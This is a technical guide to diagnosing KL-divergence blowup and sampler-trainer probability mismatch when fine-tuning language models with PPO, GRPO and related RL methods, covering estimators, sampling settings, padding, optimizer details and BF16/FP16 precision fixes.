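Either of two small changes fixes the single-token gradient of $k_3$ in the loss. nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, which closely follows verl's documentation, describes the first, an option called `k3+` that logs the value of $k_3$ but uses the gradient of $k_2$. The second change is to multiply $k_3$ by the token's importance ratio. The ratio is 1 on-policy, but its gradient adds $k_3$ to the existing weight of $1 - r$, giving $k_3 + (1 - r) = -\log r$. Neither change accounts for the KL of later tokens.

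For runs that need a penalty, the evidence for putting $k_1$ in the reward is strongest with RLOO. This was also stable in Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs with Dr. GRPO, which, like RLOO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In a GRPO run that keeps the division, leaving the penalty in the loss or adding it after computing the advantages is safer.

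## Why the policy drifts sharply from its reference

A policy has to drift from its reference to learn. If the starting model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, any policy that always solves it has a KL to reference of at least log 10, or 2.3 nats per response, on that prompt. If the starting model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the minimum is 6.9 nats. KL blowup is a rapid, uncontrolled rise in this KL, usually with text that stops making sense.

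A blowup is easier to see in a plot of the square root of the KL, because steady drift then appears as a roughly straight line, as in the unpenalized runs of Gao and colleagues. A run with a KL of 1 nat at step 100, 4 at step 200 and 9 at step 300 is drifting steadily, since the square root rises by 1 every 100 steps. If the KL is 25 nats at step 310, the square root has risen by 2 in ten steps, which would have taken 200 steps at the earlier rate.

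No single KL value separates acceptable drift from excessive drift. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends keeping the KL between 0 and 10. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats when training GPT-2 to write descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. Their continuations had 24 tokens, so these targets are 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. At the lower rate, a 500-token response would have a KL of 125 nats.

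The scale of the reward matters too. For a penalty coefficient $\beta$, Ziegler and colleagues give the optimal policy as

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The reward and $\beta$ affect this policy only through their ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal policy's KL from the reference is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the KL is 5.6 nats, and doubling the rewards raises it to 22. Runs often stop well short of the optimum, but a $\beta$ that worked with one reward model can still be far too small for another.

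### What moves first

The order in which the curves change helps to narrow down the cause.

| Cause | Early sign |
|---|---|
| Steps too large | Approximate KL within a batch, clipped fraction and gradient norm rise before the KL to reference |
| Penalty too weak or badly placed | KL to reference keeps climbing while the per-batch curves look normal |
| Poor value model (PPO only) | The value model's error is high from the start, and KL rises before the reward does |
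| Reward exploit | Proxy reward and KL rise together, often with a sudden change in response length |
| Code error | KL or importance ratios are wrong before the first update, or average KL is negative |

Update steps can be too large because the learning rate is too high, there are too many updates per batch, or the rewards are unscaled. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the KL term the "trust region" of RLHF, but a penalty in the reward cannot stop a single oversized update. The trainer computes the penalty from responses sampled before the update, so any drift the update causes changes the penalty only in the next batch.

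A poor value model causes drift because PPO code usually rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. If the value model's predictions are mostly noise, the updates are still full-sized but point in partly random directions. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that training the value model before PPO began made the policy's training more stable in a 7-billion-parameter model. Whether the value model was initialized from the reward model or the SFT model made little difference to the final result.

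When a policy drifts because it is exploiting the reward, the optimizer may be working correctly. Huang and colleagues measured KLs of about 50 and 85 nats in the two 1B runs that produced run-together summaries. Both runs earned a higher reward than the others even after the KL penalty, so the problem was not visible in their penalized-reward curves.

### Sampling settings and negative KL

A common code error is to sample tokens from one distribution and score them under another, which makes the $k_1$ estimate of KL invalid. Hugging Face's FAQ describes two common generation settings that cause this mismatch.

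The first is top-k sampling, which draws only from the $k$ most likely tokens. Suppose the reference gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the policy gives them 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The true KL is 0.09 nats. With $k = 2$, the sampler never draws C, the only token the policy has made more likely, so the average $k_1$ over the sampled tokens is −0.18.

A negative KL also turns the penalty into a bonus. At −0.18 nats per token, a 100-token response has a logged KL of −18 nats, so a coefficient of 0.05 adds 0.9 to its reward. Hugging Face warns that a policy may learn to exploit this bonus more easily than it learns the intended reward.

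The second setting is a minimum length, which stops the sampler from choosing the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. If the policy raises that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.90, all other tokens become about ten times less likely, but the sampler keeps drawing them. Each one adds −2.3 nats to the logged KL, so a minimum length of 30 tokens gives −69 nats, which adds 3.4 to the reward at the same coefficient. The FAQ describes the policy as lowering the end-of-text probability, but that would raise the probabilities of the other tokens and make the logged KL positive.

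Temperature causes a related error. Ziegler and colleagues sampled at temperatures below 1, dividing the logits by the temperature before computing probabilities. The trainer has to do the same. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1, a sampler at 0.7 draws the first 77% of the time, but a trainer that skips the division still gives it 70%. When Huang and colleagues left out the division in an informal test of their GPT-2 reproduction, KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

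The FAQ's remedy is to sample from the full distribution, with no top-k limit, a top-p of 1 and no minimum length. (Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens up to a total probability of $p$.) The defaults in Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* are a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0 and no top-k limit, so this error mostly affects runs with changed settings.

### Padding and end-of-text tokens

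Responses in a batch differ in length, so the code fills the shorter ones with padding tokens, which should not affect the result. GPT-2 has no padding token, so people often reuse its end-of-text token. Huang and colleagues advise against this because the code ignores padding during supervised fine-tuning, so it also ignores the real end-of-text token, and the model never learns to stop. Their Pythia models had a separate padding token and learned to end their summaries.

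Hugging Face's FAQ uses the end-of-text token as padding in its recommended generation settings. This is harmless if the model has already learned to stop and the trainer finds the end of each response by position. If the trainer instead masks every token with the end-of-text ID, it also masks the one that ends the response.

Padding can also shift the position numbers the model uses. With two padding tokens on the left, the first real token should still be at position 0. If the trainer puts that token at position 2, its probabilities will differ from those the sampler computed. In their GPT-2 reproduction, Huang and colleagues had to pass corrected positions to the model when scoring responses. When they also passed corrected positions to the generation function, which already makes the correction, the output collapsed.

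The reward score is unreliable when a response has no end-of-text token. The Pythia reward models learned to score only that token, so their output is undefined without it. Huang and colleagues gave such responses a fixed score of −1. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* has an option to penalize them, and its Pythia 1B example subtracts 1.0 from their scores.

### Why two Adam implementations drift differently

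Some errors leave every probability correct and only make the updates larger. The optimizer Adam scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. It also adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the divisor so that tiny gradients don't cause large steps. In their GPT-2 reproduction, Huang and colleagues traced the difference between frameworks to this constant. Leaving out the learning rate, the updates are

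$$\text{PyTorch: } \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon}, \qquad \text{TensorFlow: } \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon/\sqrt{1 - 0.999^t}},$$

where $\hat m$ is the running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ that of its square, $t$ the update number and 0.999 the usual decay rate. At the first update, the square root in the TensorFlow version is 0.032, so its constant is effectively 32 times as large. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, a weight whose gradient is also $10^{-5}$ moves by half the learning rate in PyTorch and by 3% of it in TensorFlow. The difference has mostly faded after 1,000 updates.

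In the replay of recorded data, the largest importance ratio after two epochs was 1.81 with PyTorch's Adam and 1.23 with TensorFlow's. Rewriting PyTorch's Adam in the TensorFlow style lowered the ratio to 1.25. In full training runs with GPT-2 XL, KL spiked to 17.5 in one seed, although the target was 6. A learning-rate warm-up should also help, since it too makes the early optimizer steps smaller.

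Huang and colleagues suggest that these aggressive updates may be related to negative KL. Larger drift means a larger penalty in the next batch, and later updates may then mainly reduce that penalty. But if the samples come from the policy, the expected $k_1$ cannot be negative at any learning rate, so a persistently negative average must also involve another error.

### A run with a KL of −5,530

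In *Unstable PPO training*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user describes training the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer questions from a passage, using a classifier's raw output as the reward. The training library warned that a batch's average importance ratio was about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$, above its limit of 10, and skipped the batch. It then reported a KL of −5,529.82, and the run soon failed because its numbers were no longer finite. The user had tried a different data type, a minimum length and an explicit end-of-text token, among other changes. A lower learning rate only delayed the failure.

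Both numbers rule out the learning rate as the sole cause. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a ratio of $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ means the token's recorded probability was below about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ when the policy supposedly sampled it. Even if 250,000 tokens in the vocabulary each had that probability, the policy would sample one of them only about once in ten billion draws.

The average KL of −5,530 is just as implausible. When responses come from the policy, the reference-to-policy probability ratio averages 1, so the probability that a whole response's $k_1$ falls below $-c$ is at most $e^{-c}$. A response below −20 nats should occur at most about twice in a billion. An average this negative means that the recorded probabilities did not belong to the distribution that produced the tokens, or that numerical errors had corrupted them.

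The post contains too little detail to identify the error, but the minimum length is a plausible cause in the attempts that used it. A sensible next step is to restore full sampling and print the tokens with the most negative $k_1$.

- If they are padding or follow the end of the response, the mask is wrong.
- If they are ordinary tokens that come before the minimum length, the policy is probably exploiting the blocked end-of-text token.
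- If they occur throughout the responses, top-k sampling, temperature or position numbers are more likely.

The classifier's raw outputs have no fixed range, so they should be normalized too, but only after the probabilities are correct.

### Checks before the first update

Before the first gradient step, the policy, the reference policy and the policy that sampled the batch are the same model, so their token probabilities should agree within numerical error. Checking every token is best, because positive and negative errors can cancel in an average.

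| Check | Expected result | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| KL to reference | 0 for every token | Wrong reference checkpoint, active dropout, or different padding, positions or precision |
| Importance ratio in the first minibatch | 1 for every token | Active dropout, tokens shifted by one place, or old probabilities recorded under other settings |
| Average of −log probability over the sampled tokens | Equal to the entropy | Temperature, top-k, top-p or minimum length |
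| Loss and KL from padding tokens | 0 | Faulty mask |
| Reward of a good and a bad response | Higher for the good one | Sign error or wrong input format |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so the same token gets a different probability each time. Huang and colleagues disabled it for this reason. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) recommends the ratio check and attributes any failure to a bug in reconstructing the sampling distribution. If separate engines generate and score the text, small differences between their probabilities are normal.

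The first two checks can miss a sampling error. Many trainers recompute the old probabilities with the same code they use for the new ones. If that code ignores the sampling temperature, both are wrong by the same amount, so the ratio is still 1 and the KL is still 0. The third check catches this error. In the example with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the entropy is 0.61 nats, but tokens sampled at temperature 0.7 have an average −log probability of 0.55 nats.

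The reward can have the wrong sign even when the KL curve looks normal. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The text stayed fluent, but the policy optimized for negative sentiment. Because labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the policy soon wrote only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

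After the first few updates, the approximate KL shows whether the steps are too large. ICLR Blog Track reports that it generally stays below 0.02 in correct PPO runs on games and simulated robots. A limit of 0.02 is too loose for some language-model runs. In the GPT-2 replay, the approximate KL was 0.0004 with TensorFlow's Adam and 0.0024 with PyTorch's, so both runs would have passed.

### The adaptive KL controller

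If the code is correct but KL still settles at an unsuitable level, the coefficient can adjust during training. Ziegler and colleagues updated it after each batch:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured KL is 9 and $\beta$ is 0.15. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2% to 0.153. A KL of 900 would have the same effect. Doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 updates, so the controller can correct slow drift but not a blowup that takes ten steps.

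Small batches can make $\beta$ adjust much more slowly. The version in the GPT-2 reproduction replaces the 0.1 with the number of rollouts per batch divided by a horizon of 10,000. With 1,024 rollouts, the result is still close to 0.1. With 64, $\beta$ changes by at most 0.13% per update and takes about 540 updates to double at that rate, so a small run needs a shorter horizon.

The controller can also hurt the reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a PPO run with an adaptive controller began losing reward midway because the policy had drifted so far that the KL term dominated. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher KL. The controller also responds wrongly to negative KL. It lowers $\beta$ by 2% per update, as it would for too little drift, which weakens the penalty even though a negative value in the log indicates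 a problem.

### Limiting the size of updates

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* compared several constraints on PPO with 7-billion-parameter Chinese language models. Under plain PPO, the reward kept rising while quality did not, and the failed policies wrote longer, more predictable responses.

| Constraint | Result |
|---|---|
| Divide rewards by their running standard deviation | No clear change |
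| Normalize and clip rewards | Stable for a time, but KL and length could still keep rising |
| Clip advantages | Similar to clipping rewards, but harder to tune |
| Compute importance ratios against the reference policy | Fluctuations late in training; steadier with a KL penalty, but the final policy was worse |
| Entropy bonus | Lasting stability with the right settings, but very sensitive to them |
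| KL penalty of 0.05 per token | Lasting stability |

The final recipe combined normalized and clipped rewards, a KL penalty, a pretrained value model, gradient clipping and a small buffer of old samples. Training remained stable for 10,000 steps. The later results on estimators and GRPO mean this ranking may not hold for other algorithms, but it is still a useful guide for PPO with a learned reward.

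Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit. With Adam, it mainly helps against isolated spikes. If a weight's gradient has been steady and one batch makes it 100 times as large, Adam's usual settings produce a step about 3.3 times the normal size. The spike also inflates the running average of squared gradients, which then keeps steps too small for hundreds of updates. Clipping prevents both effects. Clipping does little when the learning rate is too high throughout, because Adam largely cancels any constant change in gradient size.

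Taking fewer updates per batch limits drift more directly. The Pythia 1B example in Hugging Face's PPO documentation makes one pass over each batch, while Huang and colleagues made four. Updates can also be stopped early. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a documentation page for its teaching library, describes an implementation that makes up to 80 policy updates per batch but stops when the approximate KL passes a limit based on a target of 0.01. That target comes from non-language tasks, so a language-model run needs its own, set from a healthy stretch of training.

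Making many updates per batch is not always harmful. Hugging Face lists settings from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, that split each batch of 8,192 outputs into 16 minibatches and set the clipping parameter $\varepsilon$ to 10. With that setting, a token with a positive advantage keeps its gradient until its probability reaches 11 times its original value, and a token with a negative advantage never loses its gradient. Clipping therefore did very little to limit drift, so copying the batch settings without the learning rate and other settings would be risky.

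When the text is already incoherent, rolling back is usually better than raising the penalty, because the policy can't learn from rollouts that are all equally bad. The rollback should restore the weights, the optimizer's running averages and $\beta$ from a checkpoint saved before the KL curve bent upwards, and whatever caused the rise should be changed before training resumes. Restarting with only a lower learning rate may postpone the failure, as it did for the Gemma user.

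### Training without a KL term

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that GRPO often works without a KL penalty, especially with a verifier, as Ackermann and colleagues found on grade-school maths. Hugging Face documents a recipe with no KL term that makes one pass over each batch, averages the loss over all tokens and divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch's rewards. Its developers report that it outperformed GRPO and DAPO. This shows that a KL penalty isn't always necessary, but the recipe changes several things at once, so it doesn't show that removing the penalty caused the gain.

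The same recipe samples with a top-k of 100 and a top-p of 0.99. With a KL penalty, these settings could produce negative KL values that increase the policy's reward. A KL coefficient of zero removes this effect, although the importance ratios may still be slightly wrong.

Other results, including the maths scores of Yao and colleagues and the asynchronous runs of Shah and colleagues, support keeping some form of KL penalty. Starting without one is reasonable when the verifier is reliable and the samples are fresh, but a learned reward or stale samples make the penalty more useful. The run should record its KL to the reference in either case.

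### Resetting the reference

A fixed reference can eventually hold back a policy that is still improving, so some runs periodically replace the reference with the current policy. The best evidence for these resets on a small model is still the Pythia 1B experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, in which resets outperformed the ordinary KL penalty.

Each reset also zeroes the logged KL, so the curve no longer shows the total drift. Under the optimal-policy formula, each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. With normally distributed rewards, $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, every round ends at a logged KL of 2 nats. After four rounds, the KL from the original model is 32 nats, because $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ grows by the same amount each round. Measuring the total drift requires keeping the original weights and scoring a sample of new responses with them.

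The reference should be reset only after a gold check, never in response to a KL blowup. If the policy has already learned to write nonsense, a reset makes that policy the new reference, and the KL penalty then discourages a return to normal text.

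## Disagreement between the sampling engine and the trainer

Even with the same weights, the sampling engine and the trainer give slightly different probabilities to the same token. For a sampled token $a_t$, the gap is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{train}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{sampler}}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Logs may use "KL" for three separate quantities: this sampler-trainer mismatch, drift since sampling, and drift from the reference. The responses come from the sampler's distribution but the gradients come from the trainer's, so a nominally on-policy run is slightly off-policy. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the sampler continued with "that", while the trainer ranked a colon and a line break highest.

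### Why the same weights give different probabilities

BF16, the 16-bit number format that most runs use, has 7 fraction bits, so the next number it can store above 1 is about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice and rounds to BF16 after each addition, both results round to 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and adding that to 1 rounds to 1.0078. GPU code usually keeps running sums in higher precision, which reduces these errors but doesn't remove them.

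| Difference between the engines | Example |
|---|---|
| Order of summation | GPU code may split a long sum differently when the batch size changes. The sampler also generates one token at a time, while the trainer processes whole responses at once. |
| Kernels (the GPU programs for each operation) | vLLM merges some matrix multiplications that Hugging Face's code may run separately. |
| Where rounding happens | A kernel that combines two operations can keep the intermediate result in 32-bit precision (FP32). Two separate kernels may round it to BF16 in between. |
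| Precision | The sampler may use 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. |

The gap can be much larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks a token passes through.

### How small gaps add up

Per-token gaps between the trainer's and the sampler's log-probabilities add up over a response. If the gap averages 0.001 per token, all in one direction, it totals 2 nats over 2,000 tokens, so the two probabilities for the whole response differ by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. If gaps of the same size had random signs, the typical total would be $0.001 \times \sqrt{2000} \approx 0.045$ nats, and the probabilities would differ by about 5%.

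In practice, the sampler tends to assign its own responses a higher probability than the trainer does. Because the sampler drew the tokens, the average of $-\delta_t$ estimates the KL from the sampler to the trainer, and that KL cannot be negative. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, measured this KL on 512 responses from each of three models, with vLLM as the sampler and Hugging Face's code as the trainer.

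| Model | Average response length | KL per token | KL per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5,587 tokens | 0.00065 nats | 3.65 nats |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5,108 tokens | 0.00074 nats | 3.80 nats |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1,071 tokens | 0.00038 nats | 0.40 nats |

A difference of 3.65 nats means that a typical response is about 38 times less likely under the trainer than under the sampler. The 8B model's total is much smaller mainly because its responses were one-fifth as long, so the table isn't evidence that larger models are safer.

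### VeXact: training with no gap

A collapse in an ordinary run could have many causes, so Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, a generation engine whose token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. It uses the trainer's model code and kernels that always add numbers in the same order. The team then compared VeXact with vLLM, keeping the model, data, algorithm and settings the same.

The first experiments used REINFORCE, which makes one update per batch and has no clipping that could hide the effect of the disagreement. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run started to decline after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on a maths competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a competition score of 0.534. Qwen3-1.7B was also much more stable with VeXact.

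The next experiment used GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B with four updates per batch. GRPO needs each token's old probability for the importance ratio. The trainer can recompute this probability, or the sampler can pass on the value it used.

| Engine and source of the old probability | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM, recomputed in the trainer | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then fell to nearly zero after step 1,665 |
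| vLLM, taken from the sampler | Fell to about 0.4 but not to zero |

VeXact was also more stable with two other seeds, on a second maths dataset and on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. This is good evidence that the gap alone can ruin a run, although all the runs trained on maths.

When the trainer recomputes the old probability, the importance ratio starts at exactly 1 for every token, even if the sampler gave that token a quite different probability, so the ratio doesn't reflect the gap. The approximate KL, which compares two trainer probabilities, stayed close to the VeXact run's for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Zhong and colleagues found that the distortion was larger for tokens with negative advantages.

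When the ratio uses the sampler's own values, it includes the gap between the two engines, but the gradient still comes from the trainer's arithmetic. An update that improves the policy as the trainer computes it may therefore not improve the policy that the sampler runs. In a test on grade-school maths, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage during the first ten steps with vLLM, and none did with VeXact. The zero is surprising because updates for other tokens can move a token's probability the wrong way even when the engines match.

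The sampler's probabilities can also trigger clipping before any update. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the trainer gives it 0.37, the ratio starts at 1.23. With the usual limit of 1.2 and a positive advantage, the token gets no gradient. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) calls this "phantom clipping" and demonstrates the underlying failure with a small test that rewards Qwen3-0.6B for short responses. The model should learn to stop immediately within 100 steps. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, training failed when the trainer computed in FP32 and vLLM in BF16. It succeeded when both used FP32, or when both computed in BF16 and the trainer kept its weights in FP32.

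A Hugging Face run with BF16 weights in both engines failed at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which contradicts Hugging Face's conclusion that training fails exactly when the two engines' precisions differ and the learning rate is too small. A likely explanation is that rounding erased the weight updates. Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate per step, and at $10^{-6}$ BF16 rounds that change away for any weight larger than about 0.0003. Keeping an FP32 copy of the weights avoids this problem.

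### Switching from BF16 to FP16

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) proposed the simplest fix, which is to switch from BF16 to FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 has 10 fraction bits instead of 7, so its rounding steps are eight times finer. However, it covers a much smaller range and cannot store numbers above about 65,000. Very small gradients would round to zero, so the training code multiplies the loss by a large factor and divides the gradients by it afterwards. Common training libraries can do this automatically.

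In their measurements, FP16 made the response-level gap about 24 times smaller. They then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 maths problems that it initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually train the model to solve nearly all of them. They ran the two basic BF16 methods in two training libraries, verl and Oat.

| Method | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
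|---|---|---|
| GRPO, BF16 | 73% (verl), 84% (Oat) | Collapsed |
| GRPO with truncated token weights, BF16 | 82% (verl), 88% (Oat) | Collapsed |
| GRPO with masked response weights, BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with importance weights, FP16 | 99% | Stable |

FP16 also helped in runs with a 3B Llama-based model, a 14B Qwen model and a 30B mixture of experts. Training the 3B model became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but stayed stable in FP16. Unsloth's *FP16 vs BF16 for RL* reports that FP16 was also more stable in Unsloth's own test, with much smaller gradient norms.

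Raising precision only in the sampler can also work. In tests by Qi and colleagues, runs with a BF16 trainer and an FP32 sampler never collapsed, but generation was almost three times slower.

### Truncated and masked importance weights

Another approach leaves the gap in place and corrects for it. Each token's contribution to the loss gets the weight

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = e^{\delta_t},$$

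with both probabilities computed at the weights that generated the batch. A few tokens can have huge weights, which makes the gradient noisy. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) caps the weight at a constant $C$. Masked importance sampling (MIS) sets any weight above $C$ to zero. With $C = 2$, weights of 0.5, 1.1 and 8 become 0.5, 1.1 and 2 under TIS and 0.5, 1.1 and 0 under MIS.

Either method can also use one weight for the whole response, the product of its token weights. Unlike token weights, this product corrects for the earlier tokens that led to each position, but it varies far more. A response with the ratio of 7.4 from the earlier example would exceed the limit of 3 that Qi and colleagues used, so MIS would discard all 2,000 tokens. This helps explain why their masked run was stable but slow. They estimate that recomputing the trainer's old probabilities for these weights adds about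 25% to training computation.

Zhong and colleagues found that training closely tracked the VeXact run when they capped token weights at 2 and also rejected whole responses whose gap was too large. They give the rejection limit as 0.001 and define the gap as a sum of $k_1$ or $k_3$ over the response. With the gaps that Ke and colleagues measured, that limit on the sum would reject nearly every response, so it presumably applies to the average per token. Anyone copying the setting should check how the code applies the limit and log the share of rejected responses.

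A single cap also treats tokens unevenly. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that

$$w_t - 1 = (1 - p_t)(e^{\varepsilon_t} - 1),$$

where $p_t$ is the trainer's probability for the token and $\varepsilon_t$ the difference in log-odds between the engines. With $\varepsilon_t = 0.1$, the weight is 1.095 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 1.001 for one with a probability of 0.99. They found that the size of $\varepsilon_t$ hardly depends on $p_t$, so a fixed cap mostly affects unlikely tokens. Their method lowers the cap for likely tokens, to $1 + 2.3\,(1 - p_t)$. On Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, it averaged 34.8% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 31.4% for TIS and 31.0% without correction. All three models they trained were mixtures of experts, and the dense model they measured had much smaller gaps, so the benefit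 for small dense models is unknown.

### Making both engines round in the same places

Ke and colleagues began by comparing eager code, which runs operations one by one, with compiled code, which combines some of them. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in BF16, training was stable when both engines were eager and when both were compiled, but collapsed in both mixed cases. The defaults are a mixed case because vLLM compiles the model and Hugging Face's training code does not.

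They traced the difference to three parts of the model where compiled code keeps intermediate results in FP32, and changed the trainer to do the same. With the default set-up, training collapsed for all four models (1.5, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). Aligning all three parts prevented the collapse every time, as did aligning only the rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes token positions. Aligning RoPE alone slowed the trainer's computations by at most about 2%.

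However, aligning RoPE reduced the KL per token by only 22% on the 1.5B model and 3.4% on Qwen3-1.7B, even though training became stable on both. The average gap is therefore a poor guide to whether a run will collapse. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some parts of the model may affect updates more than errors in others. They also found that values in the three parts tend to fall at particular points between neighbouring BF16 numbers. Rounding errors there may be less likely to cancel, but no experiment has yet linked this to the collapses.

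### Low-precision and outdated samplers

Some teams accept a wider gap to generate faster. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 8-bit numbers in the sampler for Qwen3-8B-Base, which sped up generation by 10–20%. With token-level TIS and $C = 2$, accuracy stayed close to the BF16 run's, but without TIS it was noticeably lower. Storing the cache of earlier tokens in 8 bits as well raised the speed-up to 44%.

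TIS was not always enough on the 30B mixture of experts. In one experiment, a run with an FP8 sampler and a BF16 trainer crashed around step 700, when the KL between them rose above 5. Using FP8 in both engines avoided the crash, even though it made the trainer less precise.

In asynchronous runs, the sampler may also use outdated weights, which is a different problem and needs a different correction. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) showed this in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, using 40-step runs on Qwen3-0.6B. They compared an FP8 sampler with a BF16 sampler that kept its initial weights throughout. One correction they tested, score centering, subtracts the average score (the gradient of the log-probability) under the sampler's probabilities. That average is zero when the engines match.

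| Correction | Accuracy with FP8 sampler | Accuracy with outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Weights and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training with an up-to-date BF16 sampler reached 46.5%. To separate the effects of arithmetic and outdated weights in a log, Li and colleagues compute a third probability, using the trainer's code with the sampler's weights. It differs from the sampler's value because of arithmetic, and from the trainer's current value because of outdated weights.

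### The dispute over the main cause

| Work | Proposed main cause | Models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | BF16 is too coarse | 1.5B, 3B and 14B dense; 30B mixture of experts |
| Ke and colleagues | The engines round in different places | 1.5B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B dense |
| Hugging Face | Different precisions cause false clipping | 0.6B dense |
| Yu and colleagues | Rounding, amplified when the engines choose different experts | Three mixtures of experts, up to 30B |

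The stable BF16 runs with matched engines show that coarse rounding does not cause collapse when both engines round the same way. FP16 can still be a good fix because its finer rounding makes every disagreement between the engines smaller. It may help less with mixture-of-experts models. Yu and colleagues found the same 31.0% average on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B with FP16 as with no correction, although Qi and colleagues saw clear gains on their 30B model.

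In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the mismatch as an optimization problem and lower the learning rate during training. They report that changing precision was not enough to prevent collapse in their ablation. In Hugging Face's 100-step test, however, raising the learning rate tenfold made the failing runs succeed. The two results may be compatible, because larger updates can outweigh a fixed amount of numerical noise in a short test but give biased updates more chance to build up over a long run.

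### Diagnosing a mismatch

A static check before training takes little compute. It samples one response to each of a few hundred prompts, scores the same tokens with the trainer at the same weights, and compares the average log-probability gap with the 0.0004 to 0.0007 nats per token that Ke and colleagues measured. The trainer needs token IDs rather than text, because tokenizing the text again can produce a different sequence. The log-probabilities need to be stored in FP32, because BF16 values between −1 and −2 are 0.0078 apart, more than ten times the average gap.

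During training, the log should include:

- the average of $-\delta_t$ per token, and its sum per response;
- the 99.9th percentile and the maximum of $|\delta_t|$;
- the share of tokens or responses that a correction caps or discards;
- the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / (n \sum w^2)$, which is 1 when all $n$ weights are equal.

A few large weights can sharply reduce the effective sample size. If 99 weights are 1 and one is 20, it is 0.28 of the actual sample size. Li and colleagues compute this fraction for the weights that correct for an outdated sampler, and update the sampler's parameters when it falls below 0.5.

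A steady rise in the gap is more informative than a large maximum, since gaps near 1.0 are common in ordinary vLLM runs. In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, the gap grew before every collapse, until one engine gave some tokens a probability near 1 and the other gave them a probability near 0. But another failure can also make the gap rise. A policy that is becoming incoherent samples more unlikely tokens, where the same difference in log-odds produces a larger gap.

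It therefore helps to print the 50 tokens with the largest $|\delta_t|$, along with their positions and both probabilities.

| Pattern among the largest gaps | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Mostly unlikely tokens, spread throughout the responses | Ordinary rounding differences |
| Padding, or tokens near a minimum length | Faulty mask or sampling settings |
| Gaps grow towards the end of long responses | Low-precision cache or an attention error |
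| Near 1 in one engine and near 0 in the other, from the first step | Wrong weights or a broken kernel |

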